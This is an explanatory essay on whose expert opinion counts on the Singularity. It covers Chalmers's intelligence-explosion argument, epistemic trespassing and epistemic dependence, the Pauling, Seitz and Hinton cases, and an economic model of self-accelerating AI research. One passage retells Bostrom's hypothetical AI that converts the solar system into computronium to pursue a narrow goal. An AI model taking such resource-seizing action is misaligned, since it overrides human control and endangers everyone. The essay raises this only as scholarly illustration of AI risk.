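# Expert opinion on the Singularity: whose word counts outside their own field

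## Singularity-type claims and the problem of trusting experts

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a hypothetical future point when people create machines more intelligent than themselves. Most people who expect it also expect rapid and far-reaching change to follow, because such machines could design their own successors. A Singularity-type claim predicts both artificial intelligence (AI) beyond the human level and upheaval soon after. *The Singularity* (2012), an introduction on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, credits the science fiction author Vernor Vinge with popularising the name in the 1980s and 1990s, and adds that some people deride the idea.

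Physicists, philosophers, economists, Nobel laureates and AI researchers have all commented on Singularity-type claims. AI researchers know how the systems work but usually have no special training in how societies change. People vouch for a claim when they offer their own standing as a reason for others to believe it. Which of these people can legitimately vouch for a Singularity-type claim, and for which part of it, depends first on what the claim contains.

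### From Good to Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the basic argument to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He expected such a machine by 2000.

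Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and brought it to a wider public with a 1993 article, "The Coming Technological Singularity", in which he predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil spread it further with a popular book in 2005. By then the word had several meanings. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a very strict sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and the sense he adopts, Good's intelligence explosion.

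The strict sense of "singularity" comes from a companion argument about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose that human-level AIs need two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. Chalmers says the laws of physics forbid this, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to work anywhere near the physical limit. The speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are logically independent, because machines could get faster without getting cleverer, or the reverse.

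A statistician, a novelist and a philosopher did much to shape the claim, and none of them made his name in AI research. Chalmers remarks that academics largely ignored Good's article and that later discussion took place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops. The subject developed without a profession that could certify who understood it. Chalmers's own paper drew more academic attention. In *The singularity*, a reply to commentators, Chalmers (2012) thanks the contributors of 26 pieces.

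### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers starts with three definitions. AI, in his usage, is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained in a piece carried by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that Chalmers would not define any of the three. The published paper answers that complaint.) The argument then runs:

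1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a ban on the research, and a lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly empty. The argument is therefore about capacity, and someone who is sure that governments will halt AI research can accept all of it and still expect no superintelligence.

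Chalmers supports the first premise with an argument from brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that behaved as a human does would be AI. Philosophers have resisted each step. Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that any computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that the argument does not require an ordinary computer. If the brain depends on some exotic quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers might build a device that uses the same process. John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers responds by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

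The second premise gets a lighter defence, at least at first. Computer technology keeps improving, so AI that has reached the human level is unlikely to stop there. The third premise relies on Good's reasoning, which requires each generation of machines to improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough, for the series to continue. Thorstad (2022) challenges this kind of step in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the case for a singularity rests on implausible assumptions about growth. The whole argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which Chalmers admits others might question.

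Prinz (2013) mistook an outer limit in the schedule for an estimate, and concluded that superintelligence may be likely but will not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now living, unless people find ways to extend life dramatically. In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

### The separate questions inside the claim

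A person who says they "believe in the Singularity" is making several claims at once, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging another.

- Is superhuman AI possible at all? The objections of Dreyfus and Penrose belong here.
- When will it come? Chalmers allows centuries, while many advocates expected it within decades.
- How fast will things move once it exists? Chalmers allows decades for each later step. Some advocates think that the last step, from AI+ to AI++, could take days.
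- What will it do to society, for instance to work, wealth and political power?
- How dangerous is it? Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits and the end of the human race among the possible dangers, and his three premises favour neither.
- What would help? Someone may accept the danger and still doubt a particular remedy, as GiveWell (2010), a charity evaluator, did when it held that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion but that the Singularity Institute, a charity working on them, was not a strong choice for donors.

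The first question draws on physics, neuroscience and the theory of computation. The fourth belongs largely to economics and political science, and the last depends partly on whether a given organisation is any good. I. J. Good's two-step inference is short enough for anyone to follow, but it bears only on the third question and part of the first.

### Relying on people one cannot check

Nobody has the training to answer all six questions unaided. A layperson here means anyone who lacks the training to assess a question directly, including a scientist working outside their own subject. Chalmers was in this position when he discussed Kurzweil's dates, which depend on when engineers can emulate a whole brain. He reported his sense that most neuroscientists thought such estimates overoptimistic. This is deference, which means moving towards a view because of who holds it, without having checked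 their reasons.

In 1985, the philosopher John Hardwig wrote about this condition, which he called epistemic dependence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, reports Hardwig's view that laypeople rely on experts blindly, since they do not have the expert's reasons and often could not follow them. Hardwig still thought that laypeople can acquire knowledge from a source they trust in this way. Goldman found "blind" too strong, because it suggests that the trust can never be rational. A layperson who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have their own reasons to think that the expert has good ones.

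In his example, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while a man nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. You have some reason to believe him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. You have learned nothing new about the cars, but you no longer have that reason to believe him.

It is difficult to find evidence of that kind when the speaker is a scientist rather than a man at the roadside. Goldman calls this the novice/expert problem, and he is most interested in the case where two experts disagree and the novice has to decide which to trust more. A scientist can begin to assess a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions on the subject with their own, but a novice has no opinions on it, or none firm enough to use. Many of the statements in an expert's argument are also "esoteric" in Goldman's sense, meaning that the novice cannot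 tell whether they are true. Goldman thinks the novice can sometimes judge the experts anyway, and he lists five kinds of evidence for doing so, ranging from the way the experts argue to their track records.

He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. This comparison is harder to apply to Singularity-type claims because they concern an event that has not happened. No one has witnessed it, so the novice has to judge experts' reliability by their performance on other questions.

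People often confuse expertise, authority and fame. Goldman defines expertise as having many true beliefs about a subject, well beyond what most people have, and the skill to apply them to new questions. Authority, in the sense used here, means being rightly relied on, so it depends on the listener as well as the speaker. Goldman describes a version from the philosopher Richard Foley, in which a source's authority derives from the hearer's reasons for thinking that the source is well placed to know. Fame requires neither that knowledge nor those reasons, and Goldman uses the term "reputational expert" for someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not they are one.

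Under Goldman's strict definition, an expert must have mostly true beliefs about the main questions in a field. The main questions about the Singularity are still open, so nobody can yet say who the experts on it are. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence thoroughly and knows how leading people in the field interpret it. People can meet that standard today, but they may still be wrong about the Singularity.

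### Three names in a forum thread

A 2012 exchange on the forum LessWrong illustrates these distinctions. In a post titled *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem*, Luke Muehlhauser (2012), who worked at the Institute, asked readers why it came across as arrogant. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had no formal technical training and few technical publications. One reply came from an applied physicist with a Caltech doctorate who had worked with optical interferometers, instruments that split and recombine beams of light. The physicist found Yudkowsky's writing about interferometers incomprehensible and was tempted to call it wrong, but not without first discussing it in person.

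Yet the same physicist thought fairly well of Yudkowsky and the Institute. A main reason the physicist gave was that the economist Robin Hanson spoke well of Yudkowsky, which was "the best credential he has for me". Another reader added that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, and John Baez, a mathematical physicist, both seemed to take Yudkowsky seriously. The physicist could check Yudkowsky's work directly on only one topic, where the result was discouraging, and the good opinion came from people whose reasons the physicist could not see.

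Hanson, one of the three names, has unusually broad training. His George Mason University staff page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists a doctorate in social science from Caltech, master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. That equips him to comment on the economic side of the claim, and perhaps to recognise a capable thinker. But respecting a thinker doesn't imply agreeing with him, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013), formerly the Singularity Institute, published a whole book of debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The physicist also admitted that Hanson's success in attaching himself to great institutions had played a part, which is closer to fame than to expertise.

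Aaronson's case is clearer, because he put his own view in writing. In *The Singularity Is Far*, an essay from long before today's AI systems, he accepted that a Singularity was compatible with all known laws of physics. Pressed for a guess about human-level AI, he said it would take many more centuries, or millennia. He nevertheless saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the subject, much as a few should worry about asteroids. He had some standing to judge, having programmed robots for a student football team at Cornell and studied machine learning at Berkeley before he turned to quantum computing. His view could fairly be cited in the Institute's favour on whether a Singularity was possible and worth some people's time, but it counted against one happening soon. Aaronson also mentions in *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago* that he invited Yudkowsky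 to speak at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the invitation doesn't show that he agreed with him.

In the same thread, one participant quoted Baez on another outsider, the science fiction author Greg Egan. Baez had written a paper with Egan on numerical simulations of quantum gravity, and he credited Egan with finding the approximation to a difficult integral at the centre of it. Baez was describing a specific piece of work in his own subject that he knew firsthand. The participant thought academics ought to be talking about Yudkowsky in the same way, if he deserved it. The remark that Baez "seems to take him seriously" is much weaker evidence. It gave readers some reason to think that Yudkowsky was not a crank, or that his writings were worth an evening, but almost no information about whether machines would surpass people by 2030.

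There are four views on how to use expert opinion about the Singularity. The strictest is that experts should keep to their own field, because judging questions outside it is what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. A more permissive view is that experts can vouch for the parts of the claim that fall within their field, so neuroscientists could speak about brain emulation and economists about growth. Sceptics hold that experts in any field are unable to vouch for the claim, since nobody has shown that they can foresee events of this kind. Finally, some think people should judge the argument itself and ignore who is making it.

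## The view that experts should keep to their own field

Brilliant people often say foolish things about other people's subjects. Ballantyne (2018) built a philosophical argument on that observation in *Epistemic Trespassing*. He describes epistemic trespassers as people who can judge well in one field but also pass judgement in another where they lack competence. He finds the same pattern in Plato's *Apology*, where Socrates questions the most admired politicians, poets and craftsmen of Athens. Each thought he was wise about most other important matters because he had succeeded in his own craft.

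Ballantyne objects to experts forming confident opinions outside their own field. A chemist without the right evidence and skills, for example, could be correct about AI only by luck. He accepts that the chemist may still read about AI, go to seminars and question the people who build it. On this view, people deciding what to believe about the Singularity should doubt the judgement of any expert from another field, however eminent.

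### Linus Pauling and Frederick Seitz

Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. In the 1970s he and a Scottish surgeon, Ewan Cameron, reported that dying cancer patients who took the vitamin lived much longer than similar patients whose records came from the same hospital. The comparison was weak because patients were not assigned to the two groups at random, and the groups may have differed from the start. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic then ran two randomized trials and found no benefit.

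Pauling responded by accusing the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. He understood the molecule as well as anyone, but finding out whether it helps patients takes clinical trials, which a career in chemistry does not teach people to run. His mistake also harmed others. As Ballantyne points out, trespassers mislead those who trust them, and the real experts then have to spend time and money correcting the error. The makers of vitamin C tablets financed Pauling's campaign and made fortunes from it.

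Frederick Seitz was a physicist and a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. NYU's *Merchants of Doubt*, a review of historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's book of the same name, describes him as the first renowned scientist the tobacco industry recruited to help cast doubt on the evidence against smoking. Eliason's reading notes on the book, also titled *Merchants of Doubt*, quote its account of a programme he directed for the R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company from 1979 to 1985, which gave scientists $45 million for biomedical research. The research could supply evidence and expert witnesses for the company to use in court.

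Seitz and another retired physicist, S. Fred Singer, later led an attack on the climate scientist Ben Santer. *Merchants of Doubt*, in an extract published by Truthout, calls Santer one of the world's most distinguished scientists. In 1996 Seitz claimed in the *Wall Street Journal* that a chapter of an international climate report had been improperly altered after reviewers had accepted it. Santer, who had led the work on that chapter, replied that he had made the changes to answer reviewers' comments. Seitz was not a climate scientist and had played no part in the report.

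Pauling seems to have believed what he said about vitamin C. Seitz's case is less simple, because industry money and politics were involved, and ignorance of medicine or climate science can't be the whole explanation. He overstepped his field by using his standing as a physicist to make doubts about other sciences look respectable, not by handing out research grants, which isn't a scientific judgement. Newspaper readers could see that he was eminent, but most had no way to tell that his expertise was in a different field.

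### What a trespasser lacks

Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, so a field may be much narrower than a university department. An expert in a field has enough evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. An expert can still be wrong, as Isaac Newton was about many things despite being an expert on the physics of his day.

Trespassers may therefore lack the evidence, the skills to assess it, or both, as many do. A physicist who could follow the mathematics of a machine learning paper but has read very few such papers lacks the evidence. An investor who has seen every published test result but cannot tell a sound test from a flawed one lacks the skills.

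Pauling had clearly left his own field. Ballantyne thinks that most trespassing is harder to notice, because it happens on hybrid questions, which people can answer well only with evidence or skills from several fields. One of his examples is the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Another is free will. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers treated it as a matter of concepts and thought experiments, but then neuroscientists and psychologists began to contribute evidence. Philosophers who kept answering the question in the old way became trespassers, even though their own work had not changed.

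Ballantyne argues that experts who accept a claim, and who recognise that another field has relevant evidence or skills that they lack, should be less confident in the claim unless they have a good defence. He leaves open how much less confident they should be. He considers the objection that an expert can ignore another field, just as a mechanic who knows a quick, reliable test for an engine fault can ignore a second test that takes several hours. He replies that the mechanic has good reason to think the quick test is enough, whereas an expert who knows that a question is hybrid has good reason to think that answering it takes more than one field.

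The Singularity is a clear example of a hybrid question, because it combines separate questions about brains, machines, economies and governments. If Ballantyne is right, AI researchers who predict the transformation of society are trespassing just as much as the physicists and philosophers they might like to exclude. People often use the advice to "leave it to the experts" to favour AI researchers, but by Ballantyne's argument these researchers have no special authority over the claim as a whole.

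He gives trespassers two honest options. One is to learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when he studied enough neuroscience to judge what it implied for free will. The other is to retreat to a narrower question within one's own field, though that question sometimes turns out to be hybrid as well. Similarly, experts can make conditional claims. An economist who says that wages would fall *if* machines could do every job more cheaply than people is still doing economics, and has said nothing about whether such machines are coming. However, listeners have to remember the condition, which a journalist can easily drop when shortening the sentence.

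### The defences, and Ballantyne's answers

Some trespassers will say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, and sometimes they are right. Ballantyne ignores astrologers without having mastered astrology, because he has reason to think that their methods don't work. But an AI researcher who dismisses economists' work on growth as guesswork also needs a reason, as does an economist who dismisses all talk of superintelligence as science fiction. They could ask people who know the other field, or they could study it themselves, though then they would no longer be trespassing. A trespasser might also claim that the missing evidence could only strengthen their case, but evidence on a disputed question usually points in several directions.

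Another defence is that one's own field has already settled the matter. Ballantyne responds by asking why the discussion is still going on. A physicist can confidently rule out the strict version of the Singularity, which involves infinite speed, but can't use the same physics to determine whether machines will improve themselves quickly for a few decades.

Ballantyne expects trespassers to defend themselves most often by claiming that their skills carry over. The biologist Richard Dawkins, for example, has suggested that he cannot see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that a scientist like him would lack. Psychologists who have studied whether skills carry over to distant subjects are mostly pessimistic. Even if the skills did carry over, the expert would lack the other field's evidence, and a rule such as "consider other explanations" is little help to someone who doesn't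 know what the other explanations are. Ballantyne adds that most trespassers have no track record in the new field. If a classical pianist claims to play jazz like Oscar Peterson without having studied it, we ask to hear some. A physicist who forecasts the arrival of superhuman AI can't demonstrate the skill in that way, but neither can most AI researchers, so this point again counts against both.

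Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more generous to trespassers, who they think have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They still do not excuse trespassing, because people who work in a field for years develop a sense of whom to take seriously and when to be careful about disagreeing, and outsiders almost always lack it, even when they have read the right papers. A clever newcomer to AI could plausibly go wrong in this way, by treating a result as established when people in the field have privately stopped believing it and nothing in the paper gives a warning.

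Trespassers often don't realize how little they know about the other field. Ballantyne cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, according to which people who know little about a subject also tend to misjudge how little they know. He later wrote on the subject with Dunning, one of the two psychologists the effect is named after. Their *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf* describes people who dismissed scientists as untrustworthy and thought that they could say whatever they liked. Most of these people lacked a basic grasp of scientific method, while those who understood it well were more trusting. This evidence about laypeople makes the diagnosis of Pauling more believable, but it doesn't show that Nobel laureates share the weakness.

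Ballantyne suspects that we have to trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, but suggests that nobody should do it alone. If a colleague from the other field tests your answer and finds that it sounds right, your view becomes more reasonable. He calls this permission an "easement", the legal term for a right to cross someone else's land. He also recognises that an outsider may not know whether the colleague is typical of the field. This difficulty is serious in AI, where one physicist may consult an enthusiast and another a sceptic, and both will then claim to have checked their answers.

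### What experts owe to people who cannot check

Ballantyne's principle applies to experts who realise they have left their own field. Pauling apparently never realised this, yet most people would say he did something wrong. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, therefore looks for an explanation that also covers trespassers who do not admit it. He wants the explanation to depend on the trespasser being an expert, since anyone can be overconfident. He argues that experts have authority over people who depend on them and cannot check what they say, and that this authority gives them a moral responsibility. Experts who trespass abuse that authority and neglect those people. An uncle who lectures his family about politics may know just as little, but he does no comparable harm because his engineering degree doesn't make them defer to him.

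Fame makes this fault worse, because the more famous a physicist is, the more people will adopt their opinion of AI without examining it, and the fewer of those people will be able to tell that it lies outside physics. DiPaolo's account also covers cases that Ballantyne's might not, such as experts from other fields who happen to be right about the Singularity but have still asked for trust that their expertise did not earn.

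The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes a modest remedy. Experts who speak outside their field should say that they are not speaking as experts when listeners could reasonably take their words for expert testimony. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, discusses the two imaginary cases that Gerken uses to support this rule. In one, a television interviewer asks a meteorologist who specialises in the composition of the atmosphere how global warming affects sea life. In the other, a psychologist who studies colour vision appears as an expert witness and comments on the defendant's troubled social environment.

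Satta accepts that a disclaimer may be enough for the meteorologist, but he thinks the psychologist should say nothing on the matter. After hours of testimony, jurors will remember that the court presented her as an expert and may well forget that she said she wasn't one. By letting her continue, the court also suggests to them that she is qualified, whatever she says.

He supports this with a real trial. In 1988 a Texas prisoner with HIV, Curtis Weeks, spat in a guard's face, and the state charged him with attempted murder. Under Texas law the act had to be capable of killing the guard, but saliva does not transmit HIV. The prosecution's experts included a psychologist with no medical training and an orthopaedic surgeon with no formal training in infectious diseases. Both told the jury that a person could catch the virus this way. The defence's expert, who ran an HIV research programme,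 said that nobody had ever shown this. The jury convicted Weeks, and a Texas appeals court upheld the verdict because the jury had chosen to believe the prosecution's witnesses.

Most public statements about the Singularity are more like the television interview than the trial, so Gerken's rule is a reasonable minimum for them. Satta's worry about memory still applies, because people will remember the headline "Nobel laureate warns of machine takeover" but not the laureate's remark, halfway through the interview, that this was only a personal opinion. A parliamentary hearing falls between an interview and a trial, because the committee has invited the witness as an expert but has no judge to stop the witness from straying outside their field.

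### Trespass in both directions

People who hold this view usually criticize outsiders who talk about AI, such as Roger Penrose, a physicist who denies that any computer could emulate human thought. His claim concerns neurons and computation as well as the physics of the brain, so Ballantyne would ask whether he also has a neuroscientist's evidence and skills.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives the example of an expert on how viruses evolve, who will typically lack the competence to say whether a lockdown does more good than harm. An AI researcher who knows what a system can do is in the same position when asked what hospitals, employers or governments will do with it.

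Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who did much to develop the neural networks used in deep learning, made a well-known prediction of this kind in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic had more than 400, about 55 per cent more than in 2016, and American programmes offered a record of about 1,200 training places in radiology. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

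Hinton's prediction had two parts, and only one lay in his field. He could judge how fast software would get better at reading images as well as anyone, and the number of working radiologists is little evidence of whether he was right about that. The advice to stop training radiologists also required knowledge of medical practice. Radiologists talk to patients and other doctors and carry out procedures. Someone must take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, and if scans become quicker to read, doctors may order more of them. The employment figures are evidence against the advice, since patients would now be facing a shortage of radiologists if medical schools had followed it.

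This is a single case, and it is unusually famous because it went wrong, so we can't infer from it how often AI researchers misjudge other people's professions. But it illustrates a common mistake. Singularity-type claims regularly move in one sentence from what machines will be able to do to what will then happen to work or power, and an AI researcher has much more authority on the first subject than on the second.

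### Epistemic neighbours

The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson argues that experts may speak about a neighbouring field to the extent that competence in their own field gives them competence in that one. He calls this "epistemic neighborliness" and compares experts to farmers with adjoining fields, who do not own each other's land but know enough about farming to help, and whose visits alarm nobody. He thinks Ballantyne wrongly presents experts as if they were landowners in a Western, who treat every stranger as a threat until he has explained himself.

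Most of Watson's examples come from hospitals. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the doctor in charge of the patient, a specialist in blood diseases, knows that the patient cannot get enough nutrition for the transplant to succeed. She may reject the recommendation without claiming to be an expert on cancer. Similarly, an estate agent who has watched hundreds of people buy houses can spot a mistake in a mortgage document, and the lender would be foolish to ignore it. But Watson counts Andrew Wakefield, whose fraudulent 1998 paper linked a vaccine to autism, as a plain trespasser, because he was a specialist in gut diseases who presented himself as an authority on immunology.

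This corrects Ballantyne on many of the smaller questions about the Singularity. Neuroscience and machine learning overlap, so a neuroscientist may have useful things to say about whether an artificial network resembles a brain. Scott Aaronson has a background in machine learning, so he is familiar with AI too. But fields that are further apart overlap less. Knowing how to train a neural network is very little help in predicting how a parliament will react to mass unemployment, and no series of overlapping fields connects the two.

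Watson's neighbours also have two advantages that people who discuss the Singularity lack. They work together on projects whose results reveal their mistakes, such as treating a patient or constructing a building. They can also rely on settled knowledge. A family doctor who tells patients that vaccines are safe is passing on what immunologists and epidemiologists have established, even though she could not have established it herself. Watson recommends that a novice consult experts from several neighbouring fields to find out whether someone is trespassing, but he concedes that this helps little when the problem is new and the experts are unsure or divided, as they were in the first months of Covid-19 and still are about the Singularity. His argument works best for neighbours who point out errors. An economist who can show a mistake in an AI researcher's model of growth deserves a hearing,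 but one who only says that the Singularity is near has no agreed knowledge to pass on.

### Epistemic squatters

The economist Noah Smith asks who decides which experts a subject belongs to. His Noahpinion article *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* discusses Ballantyne's complaint about Dawkins, who in Smith's view had by then worked mainly on religion for at least a decade. Philosophers of religion say that Dawkins is trespassing, but Smith wonders why the subject should belong to them rather than to the clergy, or to sociologists who study religion with statistics. Several readers told him that many religious studies scholars regard the philosophers of religion as trespassers too.

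Smith's explanation is that expert communities certify themselves. Their members accept one another as experts and deny outsiders the right to judge. In chemistry this does little harm, because a real chemist can make things happen that a crank can't. Elsewhere a group may occupy a subject without having the knowledge it claims and use social disapproval to keep critics out, which Smith calls squatting. He accuses string theorists of this, who for years promised that experiments would be able to test their theory. He also accuses the "freshwater" school of economists, whose models in his view bore little resemblance to reality and led to bad advice during the financial crisis. In both cases the influential criticism came largely from people in adjacent fields, who took it to the public.

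Smith also thinks Ballantyne ignores the benefits of outsiders. He quotes a study in which researchers asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters why people dislike wearing safety gear and what might help. Each group had more original ideas for the other groups' problems than for its own. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued publicly for masks against official advice, and health authorities later adopted her position. Smith admits that the same freedom to speak as an outsider also let many cranks speak.

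His question about borders is harder to answer for the Singularity than for religion, because no profession owns the subject and anyone who claims it could be trespassing. AI researchers could tell philosophers to keep out, while the people who spent years discussing superintelligence on internet forums could say that most AI researchers had never thought seriously about it. Laypeople cannot settle the dispute by turning to the experts, because the dispute is about who the experts are. They cannot apply the chemist's test either, because nobody has yet produced a Singularity. On the claim as a whole, the charge of trespassing therefore has very little force against any particular person.

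Smith's defence of outsiders gives less support to a famous person who wants to be believed. A new idea about safety gear still has to be tried on a building site, and Tufekci gave reasons and evidence that other people could examine. These examples show why it is worth listening to people from other fields, but a physicist who vouches for the Singularity is asking to be believed before anyone has checked the claim. The dispute over which field the Singularity belongs to also doesn't change the boundaries of established fields. Oncologists could test Pauling's claim about cancer, and people who ran radiology departments knew things about the work that Hinton did not. When someone's case for the Singularity depends on a claim about medicine, wages or the brain, an outsider to the field that studies it needs one of Ballantyne's defences or the kind of knowledge that someone in a neighbouring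 field would have.

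## The view that each field can vouch for its own part of the claim

A Singularity-type claim is a hybrid question, so no expert has the evidence and skills to judge all of it. But people can break the claim into parts and ask the experts on each part, as they already do with other questions too large for one field. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, mentions biodiversity, which cell biologists, molecular biologists, geophysicists and palaeontologists explain together. In his hospital examples, specialists divide up a patient's case in the same way.

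The arrangement depends on experts knowing where their part ends. A rough division for the Singularity looks like this:

| Field | A question its experts can speak to | A question they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | What can AI systems do now, and what holds them back? | How will employers, voters and governments react? |
| Neuroscience | How do artificial networks differ from brains, and what would it take to emulate one? | When will engineers reach superhuman AI by another route? |
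| Physics | How much computing do the laws of nature allow? | Will anyone find the algorithms to make good use of it? |
| Economics | Would automated research keep speeding itself up, and what would happen to wages? | Which tasks will AI systems master next? |
| Philosophy | Does the conclusion follow, and does greater intelligence bring better goals? | Are the premises about technology true? |
| Biology and computer security | Would a particular attack work outside a laboratory? | Would an AI system, or a person using one, attempt it? |

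### What the fields contribute

Machine learning researchers can test AI systems to find out where they fail. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises results that AI companies have published about their own models. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but they often failed at complex debugging. Researchers in the field have also studied what limits progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that new algorithms helped most when developers used them with a lot of computing power, so a shortage of chips could slow AI down even if AI systems kept producing good ideas.

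Neuroscientists can judge the argument that people could create AI by emulating a brain. In 1986 the biologist John White and colleagues published a map of the nervous system of a worm with only 302 neurons. Nobody could predict the worm's behaviour from the map alone, partly because, as the neuroscientist Cornelia Bargmann has explained, chemicals in the nervous system change how the same circuit works. The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so this difficulty is a good reason to doubt early dates for brain emulation. But it casts little doubt on superhuman AI in general, because today's AI systems do not copy a brain in any detail.

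Physicists can work out how much computing is possible. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A computer running on one watt can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits per second, though one that never erased anything could in principle avoid the limit. Real chips use far more energy than this minimum, so they could become much more efficient before reaching it. A physicist can say with authority that such improvement is physically possible, but has no special knowledge of whether anyone will achieve it.

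Philosophers can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and they have also asked whether a very intelligent machine would have good goals. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. To get more computing power, it converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. The story shows that a harmless goal can lead to catastrophe if the machine has no other goals. It is not evidence about whether companies will build such single-minded machines, which is a question for people who study how training shapes AI systems.

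Biologists and security specialists know how often attacks that look simple in theory fail in practice. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo, with no confirmed infections. The microbiologist Paul Keim and colleagues later tested samples from the site and found that they matched a strain used to vaccinate animals. When an AI executive warns that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, a biologist can say which steps are hard and whether written advice would help with them, but not how many people will try.

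### When would AI research speed itself up?

Economists have written in the most detail about whether an intelligence explosion would happen. I. J. Good thought that one would "unquestionably" follow from his ultraintelligent machine, but Cunningham and colleagues disagree. Good ideas might become harder to discover, or the machines might run short of something other than intelligence, such as data or computing power for experiments.

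Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. If next year's methods produce an equally capable AI system with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled. Efficiency can affect later research in two ways. Past discoveries may make new ones easier or harder to find, and greater efficiency makes AI systems more capable, which helps researchers find further improvements.

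The economists measure each effect as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. Elasticities along a loop multiply, and separate loops add up. The condition for research to keep speeding itself up is:

(effect of efficiency on discovery) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

The threshold is 1 because, when efficiency is 1 per cent higher, discoveries must come 1 per cent faster to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency directly speeds up discovery by 0.3 per cent and also raises capability by 2 per cent, and that each 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3 per cent. The total is 0.3 + (2 × 0.3) = 0.9, so growth gradually slows. If the effect of capability on discovery rises to 0.4, the total becomes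 1.1 and growth accelerates without any extra people or computers. In farming and semiconductors, where AI does not help with discovery, the elasticity has been well below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how close AI research is to this threshold, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In their data, a 2.7-fold rise in computing power has gone with a gain of about 6.5 points, and they assume that a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency brings the same gain. They also assume that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, since both have roughly tripled each year. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if those 6.5 points make researchers at least 2.7 times as productive, which means raising their productivity by about 15 per cent per point.

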